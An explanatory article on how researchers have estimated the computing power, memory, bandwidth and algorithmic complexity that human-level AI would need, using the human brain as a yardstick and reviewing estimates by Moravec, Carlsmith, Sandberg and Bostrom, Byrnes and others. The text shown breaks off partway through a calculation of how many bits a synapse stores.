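# Compute, memory, bandwidth and algorithmic complexity: four requirements for human-level AI and how each has been estimated

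## What the four requirements are

Researchers have tried to estimate what human-level artificial intelligence (AI) requires, meaning how powerful a computer and how complex a program would be enough to do the intellectual work of a human being. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated the signal traffic of the brain's nerve cells in 1958. The best-known forecasts came later, from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the processing power and memory needed to match the brain's general intellectual performance. He extrapolated past hardware trends and predicted that cheap machines would have both in the 2020s.

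Such forecasts are based on the idea that the brain is a physical object that produces human intelligence, so a machine with the brain's capacity has enough capacity to do the same. But "capacity" covers several things. A fast computer can still be limited by too little memory or by slow access to it, and no computer does anything useful without a suitable program. The four requirements are therefore how many operations per second the machine must perform, how much data it must store, how fast it must move that data, and how complex its program must be. This division is a convenient way to sort the literature. Most authors estimate one or two of the quantities, and no standard scheme covers all four.

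### The quantities and their units

The usual unit of computing speed is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP without the "/s" counts the total operations in a job. Moravec used an older unit, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives up to 10^14 FLOP/s for the V100, a processor that then cost about $10,000, and about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion. Fugaku is thus about 4,000 times faster, a difference of between three and four orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

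Memory is measured in bits, or in bytes of eight bits each. Memory capacity is how much a system could hold, while stored information is how much learned, incompressible content it does hold. The two can differ greatly. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives the deliberately silly example of a language model with 10^11 adjustable numbers, set at random and then trained on a single fragment of text. The model has an enormous capacity but stores almost no learned information.

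Data movement is measured in bytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can pass between a processor and its memory, and interconnect bandwidth is the rate between one processor and another. Latency is the delay before a piece of data arrives, which can be long even when bandwidth is high. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can perform about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s but can fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from its memory. If it does fewer than about 80 operations for every byte it fetches, part of its arithmetic hardware sits idle.

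Much of the literature deals only with operations per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith estimated only FLOP/s, mainly because a colleague needed that figure for work on the cost of training AI systems. He named memory and memory bandwidth as further constraints on any real machine. His estimates assume that the machine has enough of every other resource to make full use of its FLOP/s, but not an absurd amount, because a machine with absurdly large memory could look up answers in a giant precomputed table and hardly calculate at all.

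Carlsmith's impression was that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in practice. He cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation whose connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) similarly finds that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth are the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain.

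### Three meanings of "algorithmic complexity"

Algorithmic complexity is the hardest of the four requirements to define, because the term can mean how long a program is, how its running time grows, or how hard the program is to find.

Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that does the job. Hutter, in *Algorithmic complexity*, illustrates the idea with two strings of 32 digits. One of them alternates 0 and 1 throughout and shrinks to "16 repetitions of 01". The other has no visible pattern, and presumably nothing describes it more briefly than the string itself. In symbols, the complexity of a string x is

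K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

where p is a program and U is a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A different choice of U changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. There is no general procedure for computing K, but any program that works puts a ceiling on it. For a mind, the program in question is the one that exists before any learning; whatever the system then picks up from experience counts as stored information.

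Computer scientists also use "complexity" for the way running time grows with the size of the problem. Comparing every pair of items in a list of n takes about n²/2 steps, so doubling the list quadruples the work. Trying every subset of the list takes 2^n steps, so adding one item doubles the work. Both programs fit in a few lines, so a program's length is a poor guide to its speed. "Levin" complexity, which appears in Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic information theory*, combines the two by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. With logarithms to base 2, running a thousand times longer adds about ten bits. Estimates of human-level AI don't list running time as a separate requirement. They count it as part of the demand for computation, since a method whose work grows steeply needs more operations.

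Search cost is the computation or human effort needed to find or train a program that does the job. Even a short program can be very hard to find, because there are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits and a blind search might have to try most of them. Research and training can do better than blind search, and much of the argument about AI timelines is over how much better. Description length and search cost are the two senses of complexity that researchers have estimated as separate requirements.

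### Running, training and discovering

Each of these numbers depends on the stage of the work. Running a finished system usually takes the fewest resources. Training it means running it repeatedly while adjusting it, and discovering how to build it includes all the failed attempts to find a design worth training.

Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A V100 running at its full speed of 10^14 FLOP/s could classify 10,000 pictures a second but would need 28 hours to do the training. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played 4.9 million games against itself in training. A forecast that compares the brain only with the hardware needed to run a system therefore leaves out the compute needed to train it, which may be much larger.

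The same distinction between training and running applies to brain simulation, where fitting a model's parameters to experimental data corresponds to training. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate only the resources needed to run a simulation, because those needed for fitting vary too much with the model, data and method for them to give a reliable general figure.

It is even harder to estimate what discovering the algorithms will take. Grace (2015) asked what happens once big projects can afford as much computation as the brain uses. Human-level AI might follow immediately if the brain relies on easy algorithmic ideas, but it could take years longer if the ideas are hard. Algorithms also keep improving after the first success, so later versions of a program tend to need less hardware. Byrnes therefore estimates running costs as of three years after the method becomes widely known.

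### What counts as human-level

In most of these estimates, "human-level" means roughly the abilities and speed of one adult, but authors differ over which adult and which abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten areas, including reasoning, memory and speed, but not physical skills. They reject the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults as a standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions, rates this one highly for naming its reference group precisely, but notes that it leaves open whether performance counts if somebody has to prompt the system for it.

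Carlsmith's target is any cognitive task that the human brain can perform, where a task is a relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it. The time limit means that the task requires a certain number of operations per second. The target does not include consciousness or a brain with every human talent at its peak.

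Byrnes's standard is the ability to invent new science and technology as well as von Neumann could, at human speed. A higher standard does not necessarily require a bigger computer. When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for AI on a par with humans. Byrnes thought this was at least three and a half orders of magnitude too high, even though the forecasters' test was much easier than his. He suggested that a huge language model might pass the easier test by brute force, whereas a system at von Neumann's level would need new ideas.

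Whole brain emulation is a separate goal: running a model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal workings at a chosen level of detail. At fine levels of detail, this can require vastly more computing resources than performing the brain's tasks some other way. An emulation can also fail to perform some of those tasks. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues work out the hardware needs of two reference models, but both leave out long-term changes in the connections between neurons, so neither could form a new memory.

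### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain is the common reference point because it is the only proven example of human-level intelligence. Its main signalling cells are neurons. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The typical size of this effect is the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and neuroscientists think these changes underlie learning and memory.

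The brain has about 10^11 neurons. The more exact figure of 86 billion is widely cited, but *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that it rests on four male brains, which support only an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women's brains gives 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty is small compared with the many orders of magnitude that separate estimates of the requirements for human-level AI.

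The number of synapses, about 10^14, is less certain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts from the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, which has some 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in total. The neocortex fills about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. Scaling up by volume gives 1.8 × 10^14 synapses for the whole brain, while scaling up by energy use gives 3.2 × 10^14.

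Firing rates are the least certain of the three. The best guess in AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* is that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 2 times per second, far below the figures of up to 200 in some informal sources. Experiments tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, perhaps 90% of the total, so recordings may overstate the average about tenfold. The brain's energy budget suggests a rate of about 0.16 spikes per second in the neocortex, which scales to about 0.29 for the whole brain. AI Impacts calls both lines of reasoning relatively weak. Together, the synapse count and the firing rate imply that between 10^13 and several times 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses every second.

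These counts can show how much compute is sufficient, but not how much is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating whether there are enough bricks to bridge a river by looking at one old bridge. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but the minimum could be far lower. If the old bridge is steel, the builder must first work out how many bricks would replace that much steel, and converting spikes into FLOP/s poses the same problem. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough with the right software, but much less compute might also be enough.

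Researchers disagree about how much smaller. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that also use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, but if Christiano is right, the brain's budget is near the minimum for those tasks. Byrnes thinks irrelevant work, such as processing smells, inflates the budget by perhaps a factor of two. He is more uncertain about how well silicon chips suit the brain's algorithm.

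Even a claim of sufficiency depends on knowing which biological details a model can leave out. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported models that reproduce specific behaviours.

### The binding requirement

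A machine has to meet all its requirements at once, so the one furthest from being met sets the date or the price. To find it, divide the amount needed by the amount available for each quantity. The largest ratio marks the binding requirement. In a comment under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a reader gave what amounts to a worked example, a model with 10^14 synapses running on the RTX 4090:

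- Arithmetic: 10^14 FLOP/s needed ÷ 8.3 × 10^13 available ≈ 1.2
- Memory bandwidth: 10^14 bytes/s needed ÷ 10^12 available = 100

One card can handle almost all the arithmetic, but the data traffic needs a hundred, and most of the arithmetic hardware on those cards would sit idle. With a hundred cards, data must also pass between them, so interconnect bandwidth becomes another ratio to check. Byrnes rejects the bandwidth figure because he thinks the brain stores far less than a byte per synapse, and by his numbers one card is more than enough.

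Algorithmic complexity fits the scheme less well, because nobody can buy description length by the unit. The closest equivalent is the effort needed to search for the program, divided by the computers and researchers available.

The available compute, memory and bandwidth keep growing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years with little increase in cost. The law covers only transistors, and bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, so a requirement that was once easy to meet can become the limiting one.

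## How many operations per second the brain's work takes

Estimates of the brain's computation run from about 10^12 operations per second to 10^30 and beyond. The people who made them mostly agree on the basic biology but disagree about how closely a machine has to copy it.

### Scaling up from the retina

If a computer can already do the job of one part of the brain, its speed gives a starting point for the rest. Moravec chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand its job unusually well, and researchers in his own field, robot vision, had written programs that do similar work. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the rest of the brain. Each carries signals about edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and Moravec took the retina to process about ten such million-point images per second. Robot vision programs needed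 about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the retina's work comes to

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

By Moravec's figures, the brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres and is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying his estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

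Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips to work through chess moves about as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS could. That is a thirtieth of the estimate for the whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. The check is weak because no independent evidence sets the efficiency at a thirtieth. If the retina calculation had come out ten times lower, an efficiency of a third would have explained the match equally well.

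The ratio between brain and retina matters more, and Moravec's own estimates changed with it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 per second. The computers available to AI researchers then managed 10^6. John McCarthy, his adviser and a founder of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, so Moravec's figure struck people as horribly pessimistic. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's, and got 10^14. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 10^8 for the retina and 10^11 for the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000, which would lower the estimate to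 10^12.

Even the highest of these figures assumes very efficient software. Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 10^11 neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method and lists other examples. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, also started from the retina and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Kurzweil got 10^14 from a model of how the auditory system locates sounds. He got 10^15 from a simulated patch of the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons. Simulating the patch's 10^4 neurons took 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron, which he multiplied by the brain's 10^11 neurons. The engineer Eric Drexler compared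 the brain with neural networks that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough.

Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight than those from counting the brain's signals. The retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, and the full function of the visual cortex, another common starting point, is unclear. The programs may also reproduce only part of what the retina or visual cortex does. Moravec's figure comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each fibre leaving the retina. Some neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells use at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, ten thousand times as many, though they could be using more compute than necessary. In another test Carlsmith lists, a far simpler model's predictions had a correlation of 80% with a retinal cell's responses to film of natural scenes. The cell's responses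 to repeated showings had a correlation of only 85 to 90% with each other, so the simple model had little room to improve.

### Counting spikes

The most common approach multiplies the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second by the number of operations needed to process each one. Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second.

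In the simplest model, the program uses one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse, to add the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either happens or doesn't. The addition can also be low-precision. Estimates of the information in a synapse's strength run from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

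His high figure is 100 FLOP per arrival. After a spike, channels in the receiving neuron's membrane open and close over some 20 milliseconds, and the timing may affect when the neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this, and Carlsmith goes up to 100 to leave room for other complications. The range is then

10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

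A model must also work out when each neuron fires. This looks cheap, since the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. But a model may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second, while an average synapse receives one spike a second at most. For 10^11 neurons, the cost depends on the neuron model:

- The simple unit used in artificial neural networks, checked every 10 milliseconds: 10^13 FLOP/s
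- Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron, at 13 FLOP per millisecond: about 10^15 FLOP/s
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through the membrane, at 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond: about 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith's best guess is that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the task requires. Simpler models have had mixed results in tests. One matched 96% of the spikes of a more detailed model to within two milliseconds. Another, tested on real neurons in a dish, predicted 82% of the spikes of one cell type but only 60% of those of pyramidal cells, the main type in the cortex. Many such tests inject current directly into the cell body, so they bypass whatever happens in the dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its input.

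The estimate must also cover learning, since a machine that matches the brain must be able to learn new tasks. Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per arriving spike for this. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, adds about as much compute as running the network takes, and several neuroscientists he consulted thought the brain's overhead for learning was similar. Some of the physical changes behind learning are also slow. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3 to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that learning could take more compute, because the brain may also tune its ion channels as it learns, and it has far more of those than synapses.

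Brain cells have other ways of signalling, but Carlsmith adds almost nothing to his estimate for them. Neuropeptides are large molecules that drift between cells and influence whole groups of neurons, but a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also do some signalling. They are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron, so it would be surprising if glia did most of the computing. Carlsmith is less sure about electrical synapses, where current flows directly from one neuron to the next. They are rarer than chemical synapses, but a model may have to update them at every time step.

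Carlsmith's overall range for modelling the brain's mechanisms stays at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and his median for one specific type of brain model is near 10^15. He puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He trained in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts, but he describes the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

Earlier authors used the same method with different inputs. In 1958 von Neumann multiplied 10^10 nerve cells by about 14 impressions per second, which gives only about 10^11 bits per second, partly because he did not count synapses separately. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

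If the 200 stands for an average firing rate, it is far too high. Carlsmith cites a calculation that, at 1.8 spikes per second, the neurons of the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body. With one spike per second instead of 200, Kurzweil's estimate comes to 10^14. In 2005 Kurzweil also gave an upper figure of 10^19 for simulating a particular person's mind, assuming 1,000 calculations for each event at a synapse.

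### A ceiling from the energy supply

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much information it can process with that. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The ceiling follows in three steps:

1. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.
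2. Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, so the brain can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.
3. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit that the brain erases, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's work.

Carlsmith quotes a version by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, that puts the ceiling at 1.6 × 10^22. It starts from 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half of what the formula gives.

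The third step is the doubtful one, because a physical process such as swirling water can use very little energy and still take an enormous number of operations to simulate. The argument works only if the computer can skip the physical detail and reproduce just the information processing. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be above the ceiling.

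The requirement may well be far below this ceiling. According to one study that Carlsmith cites, cells and synapses use an estimated 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy for each bit they handle. If that held for the whole brain, the ceiling would fall to between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^16 bits per second. This is close to the range from counting spikes, although bits and FLOP are different units.

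### Simulating the brain in biological detail

The computing power needed for whole brain emulation depends on how finely the model copies the brain's biology. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes eleven levels of detail. The two coarsest treat the brain as a set of large modules, and the finest includes quantum effects. The paper gives processing figures for the eight levels in between. Each level includes everything in the next coarser level and adds more detail.

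| Level | What the model adds | FLOP/s | Storage (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons, and the connections between them | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Spikes and changing synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in many small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules of metabolism | 10^25 | 10^6 |
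| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes, which are proteins joined together | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | Where those complexes are inside the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 | The position and motion of every single molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

Each processing figure is the number of items to track, times the FLOP per update, times the updates per second. Level 3 has 10^13 connections at 1 FLOP each, updated 100 times a second, or 10^15 FLOP per second. Level 9 has 10^21 items at 1,000 FLOP each, updated a million times a second, or 10^30 FLOP per second. From Level 3 to Level 9, storage grows by a factor of 20 million and processing by a factor of 10^15, because a finer model not only has more items to store but must also update each one more often and do more work per update.

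Two entries do not match their inputs. For level 4, 10^15 connections, each updated 1,000 times per second at 10 FLOP per update, require 10^19 FLOP per second, ten times the printed figure. For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 FLOP per compartment per millisecond, which gives 10^21 FLOP per second, a tenth of the printed figure. These tenfold errors hardly matter because the levels span 28 orders of magnitude.

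Sandberg and Bostrom say a system has scale separation when its large-scale events do not depend on the fine details of its small-scale ones. If the brain has this property, nobody would need the lower rows of the table. Computers have it, since a programmer can predict what a chip will calculate from its logic without tracking the electric currents inside it. Turbulent water does not, because small eddies grow and change the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at one or more levels between atoms and whole brain regions. They conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if it has none.

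They held a workshop in Oxford in 2007 and informally asked the participants which level an emulation would need. Most answers fell between levels 4 and 6, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two people thought a coarser model might do, and two thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. Carlsmith points out that people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a representative sample of experts. The participants were also answering a harder question than his. One of them, John Fiala, thought an emulation needs at least level 4 to capture what makes one brain different from another, but a machine that only has to match human abilities doesn't need to preserve those differences.

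Level 4 and Carlsmith's estimate both describe networks of spiking neurons, but level 4 requires ten times as much compute as the top of his range and a thousand times his median. Much of the gap comes from how often synapses are updated. Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, while Carlsmith counts only the arriving spikes. For 10^15 synapses at one FLOP per update, updating at fixed intervals takes 10^18 FLOP/s and updating only when spikes arrive takes 10^14 to 10^15. Skipping idle synapses therefore reduces the compute by three or four orders of magnitude without leaving out any spikes, provided that nothing important happens at a synapse between them.

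### The dispute over dendrites

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in 2015 that the brain performs at least 10^21 FLOP/s. He thought earlier estimates were too low because they treated a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires. Dendrites can produce electrical spikes of their own, which may amplify signals in neighbouring branches before anything reaches the cell body. Dettmers therefore compared a single neuron to a small convolutional network, the kind of neural network that recognises images by applying the same small filter at every position. His estimate multiplies the size of a neuron's input by the size of its filter:

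One estimate of the brain's computation is 8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (5 branches × 50 dendrites × 5 time steps) ≈ 10^21 FLOP/s.

The five time steps are based on psychological evidence that people need roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds, or about 2 to 6 frames of video, to recognise an object reliably. Dettmers called the result a lower bound because it leaves out learning, gene regulation and glia, among other things. He also doubted that engineers could do the same work with less computation, arguing that brains use so much energy that evolution must have optimised them heavily.

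Byrnes objects to multiplying the number of synapses on a neuron by the number of branches, because most synapses are nowhere near most branches. If distant synapses affect a branch at all, a program can add up the activity on each dendrite and pass on only the total. The work then grows with the number of synapses plus the number of branches, about 10,000, instead of their product, 2.5 million.

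Dettmers also combines each of five recent moments at the synapses with each of five at the branches, but Byrnes argues that a program can instead keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it once per step. Most synapses have also been silent for the last few hundred milliseconds, so skipping them cuts the computation by another factor of ten. Together these changes lower the estimate about 50,000-fold. Byrnes used this to argue against 10^21 and did not offer the lower number as his own estimate.

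Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the funder of Carlsmith's report, gave a more general version of the argument. Dendrites form a tree, so a neuron cannot have more branching points than inputs, which limits how much computation the branches can add. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one non-linear function, such as a threshold, that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body combines the results, the total is only 1,120 FLOP. Even with one function for every input, the total rises at most about elevenfold.

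This reassurance depends on the example's assumption that the model processes every input at every time step. If the model processes synapses only when spikes arrive but has to check the branches every millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise the total compute a hundredfold or more.

The best evidence in Carlsmith's report that a neuron's work takes many operations per second is a 2020 experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one pyramidal cell from the rat cortex. Only a large network of seven layers succeeded, and Carlsmith calculates that it needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about the same as Dettmers's figure. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, a network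 with a single hidden layer was enough, so the complexity seems to come from that receptor rather than from biological detail in general.

A neuron may do much less useful work than a large network that predicts its behaviour. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. The researchers also thought that a smaller network might be able to predict the neuron. They proposed testing a neuron's abilities directly by trying to teach a living pyramidal cell a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If a single cell could do that, it would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons.

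### Doing the brain's work without simulating it

Byrnes's own estimate for human-level AI is 10^14 FLOP/s or less. He expects that once researchers understand the brain's algorithm, they will be able to run it directly instead of simulating the brain, which would take far more computation. Similarly, a computer can multiply two numbers in a single operation, but it needs vastly more operations to get the same answer by simulating a pocket calculator.

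Two examples from Carlsmith show how large the difference can be. The V100 processor has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock ticks per second. An engineer who did not know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers 10^14 FLOP/s, so that estimate is 200,000 times too high. Programmers have also simulated the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. The original ran at about a million ticks per second. On a computer with a clock a thousand times faster, the simulated chip ran at only a thousand ticks per second, so the simulation was about a million times less efficient than the original.

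Biologists have found cases where the same shortcut seems to work on nervous tissue. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think its dendrites and cell body carry out a few operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. A program could do that arithmetic in a handful of steps and ignore the ion channels. Brains may also use many cells to do one job. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that about ten variables can describe most of their joint activity. Some of this redundancy may protect the brain against unreliable single neurons, and a digital computer doesn't need that protection. Carlsmith says he would have investigated this possibility first if he had had more time, because it could make the true requirement much lower than his range.

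The calculator comparison is limited because engineers can skip a calculator's transistors only by knowing that the device multiplies, and nobody knows the corresponding operation for most of the brain. Skipping the brain's physical details might reduce the computation by a factor of a million, or by only a little if those physical processes do useful work that digital chips can imitate only very inefficiently. For example, a single wire can add two electric currents, while a digital chip needs a whole circuit to add two numbers. Byrnes's figure therefore depends on a prediction about what researchers will find when they work out the brain's algorithm. Moravec's 10^14 similarly assumes that the rest of the brain is as easy to imitate as he thought the retina was.

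### Where the spread comes from

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from what each author assumes a model can leave out while still doing what the brain does. Levels 3 and 9 of Sandberg and Bostrom's table, which differ in how much biological detail they include, are fifteen orders of magnitude apart. Uncertainty about basic anatomy explains little of the disagreement. Carlsmith's synapse counts and firing rates each vary by a factor of ten. Replacing his rates with the 100 or 200 spikes per second of some older estimates adds two or three orders of magnitude, but the brain lacks the energy to sustain those rates on average. The number of operations needed to process one spike adds another two orders of magnitude, and updating every synapse at fixed time steps adds three or four.

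Experiments can't easily settle how much biological detail a model of the brain needs, because testing whether a simplified circuit still does its job requires knowing what the job is. Carlsmith found that, without that knowledge, experts rely on different starting assumptions. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out.

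Better recordings alone may not bring the two groups into agreement. In 2017 Kording and his colleague Eric Jonas applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not work out how the chip processes information.

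## How much must be stored

Estimates of how much the human brain stores range from about 10^9 to 10^20 bits, mainly because researchers have measured different things. Some count synapses to estimate the brain's memory capacity, and usually get tens or hundreds of terabytes. Others estimate how much information is actually stored by testing what people remember, and the best-known result is a few hundred megabytes.

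### Counting synapses

Moravec took synapses to be the main site of memory, since molecular changes can put a synapse into any of several distinguishable states. He assumed each synapse has enough states to store one byte, which requires 256. The brain's 10^14 synapses would then hold 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes.

Moravec saw support for this estimate in the history of computers. Dividing a computer's memory by its speed gives roughly the time it needs to run through its whole memory once. Since the first electronic machines, this time had stayed near one second, or one megabyte per MIPS. The first Macintosh, sold in 1984 with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, seemed very fast but could run only small programs. He found a later model with the same speed and four megabytes intolerably slow. His estimates for the brain, 100 million megabytes and 100 million MIPS, also have a ratio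 of one megabyte per MIPS. The match is weak evidence, because he had assumed that each synapse stores one byte, and his estimate of the brain's speed had risen a hundredfold since the 1970s.

According to AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain*, computational neuroscientists commonly think the brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes, and assume about one byte per synapse. With AI Impacts' own count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, the same method would give 180 to 320 terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 8,000 terabytes for a spiking emulation equals eight bytes for each of 10^15 synapses. AI Impacts lists several weaknesses in the one-byte method: a synapse may hold more or less than a byte, some synapses may store nothing, the brain may keep some information elsewhere, and synapses may not be independent of one another.

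### Measuring synapses

Researchers can measure the number of states. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories. The block was only 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, but it contained 449 synapses and 287 complete dendritic spines. Spines with larger heads have stronger synapses, so the team used head volume as a measure of strength.

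Some of the variation in synapse size could be accidental, so a wide range of sizes does not prove that synapses store much. The team therefore looked for places where one axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The team found ten usable pairs in the block and seven more in tissue from two other rats. Within a typical pair, the standard deviation of the two sizes was only 8.3% of their mean. It was 39% for 127 pairs that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, and those pairs were no more alike than random ones.

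The number of bits follows in three steps:

1. Bartol and colleagues count two sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time. With a variation of 8.3%, each size must then be about 17% larger than the one below it.
2. The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest, which leaves room for log 60 ÷ log 1.17, or about 26 sizes.
3. Picking out one of 26 sizes takes log2 26, or about 4.7 bits.

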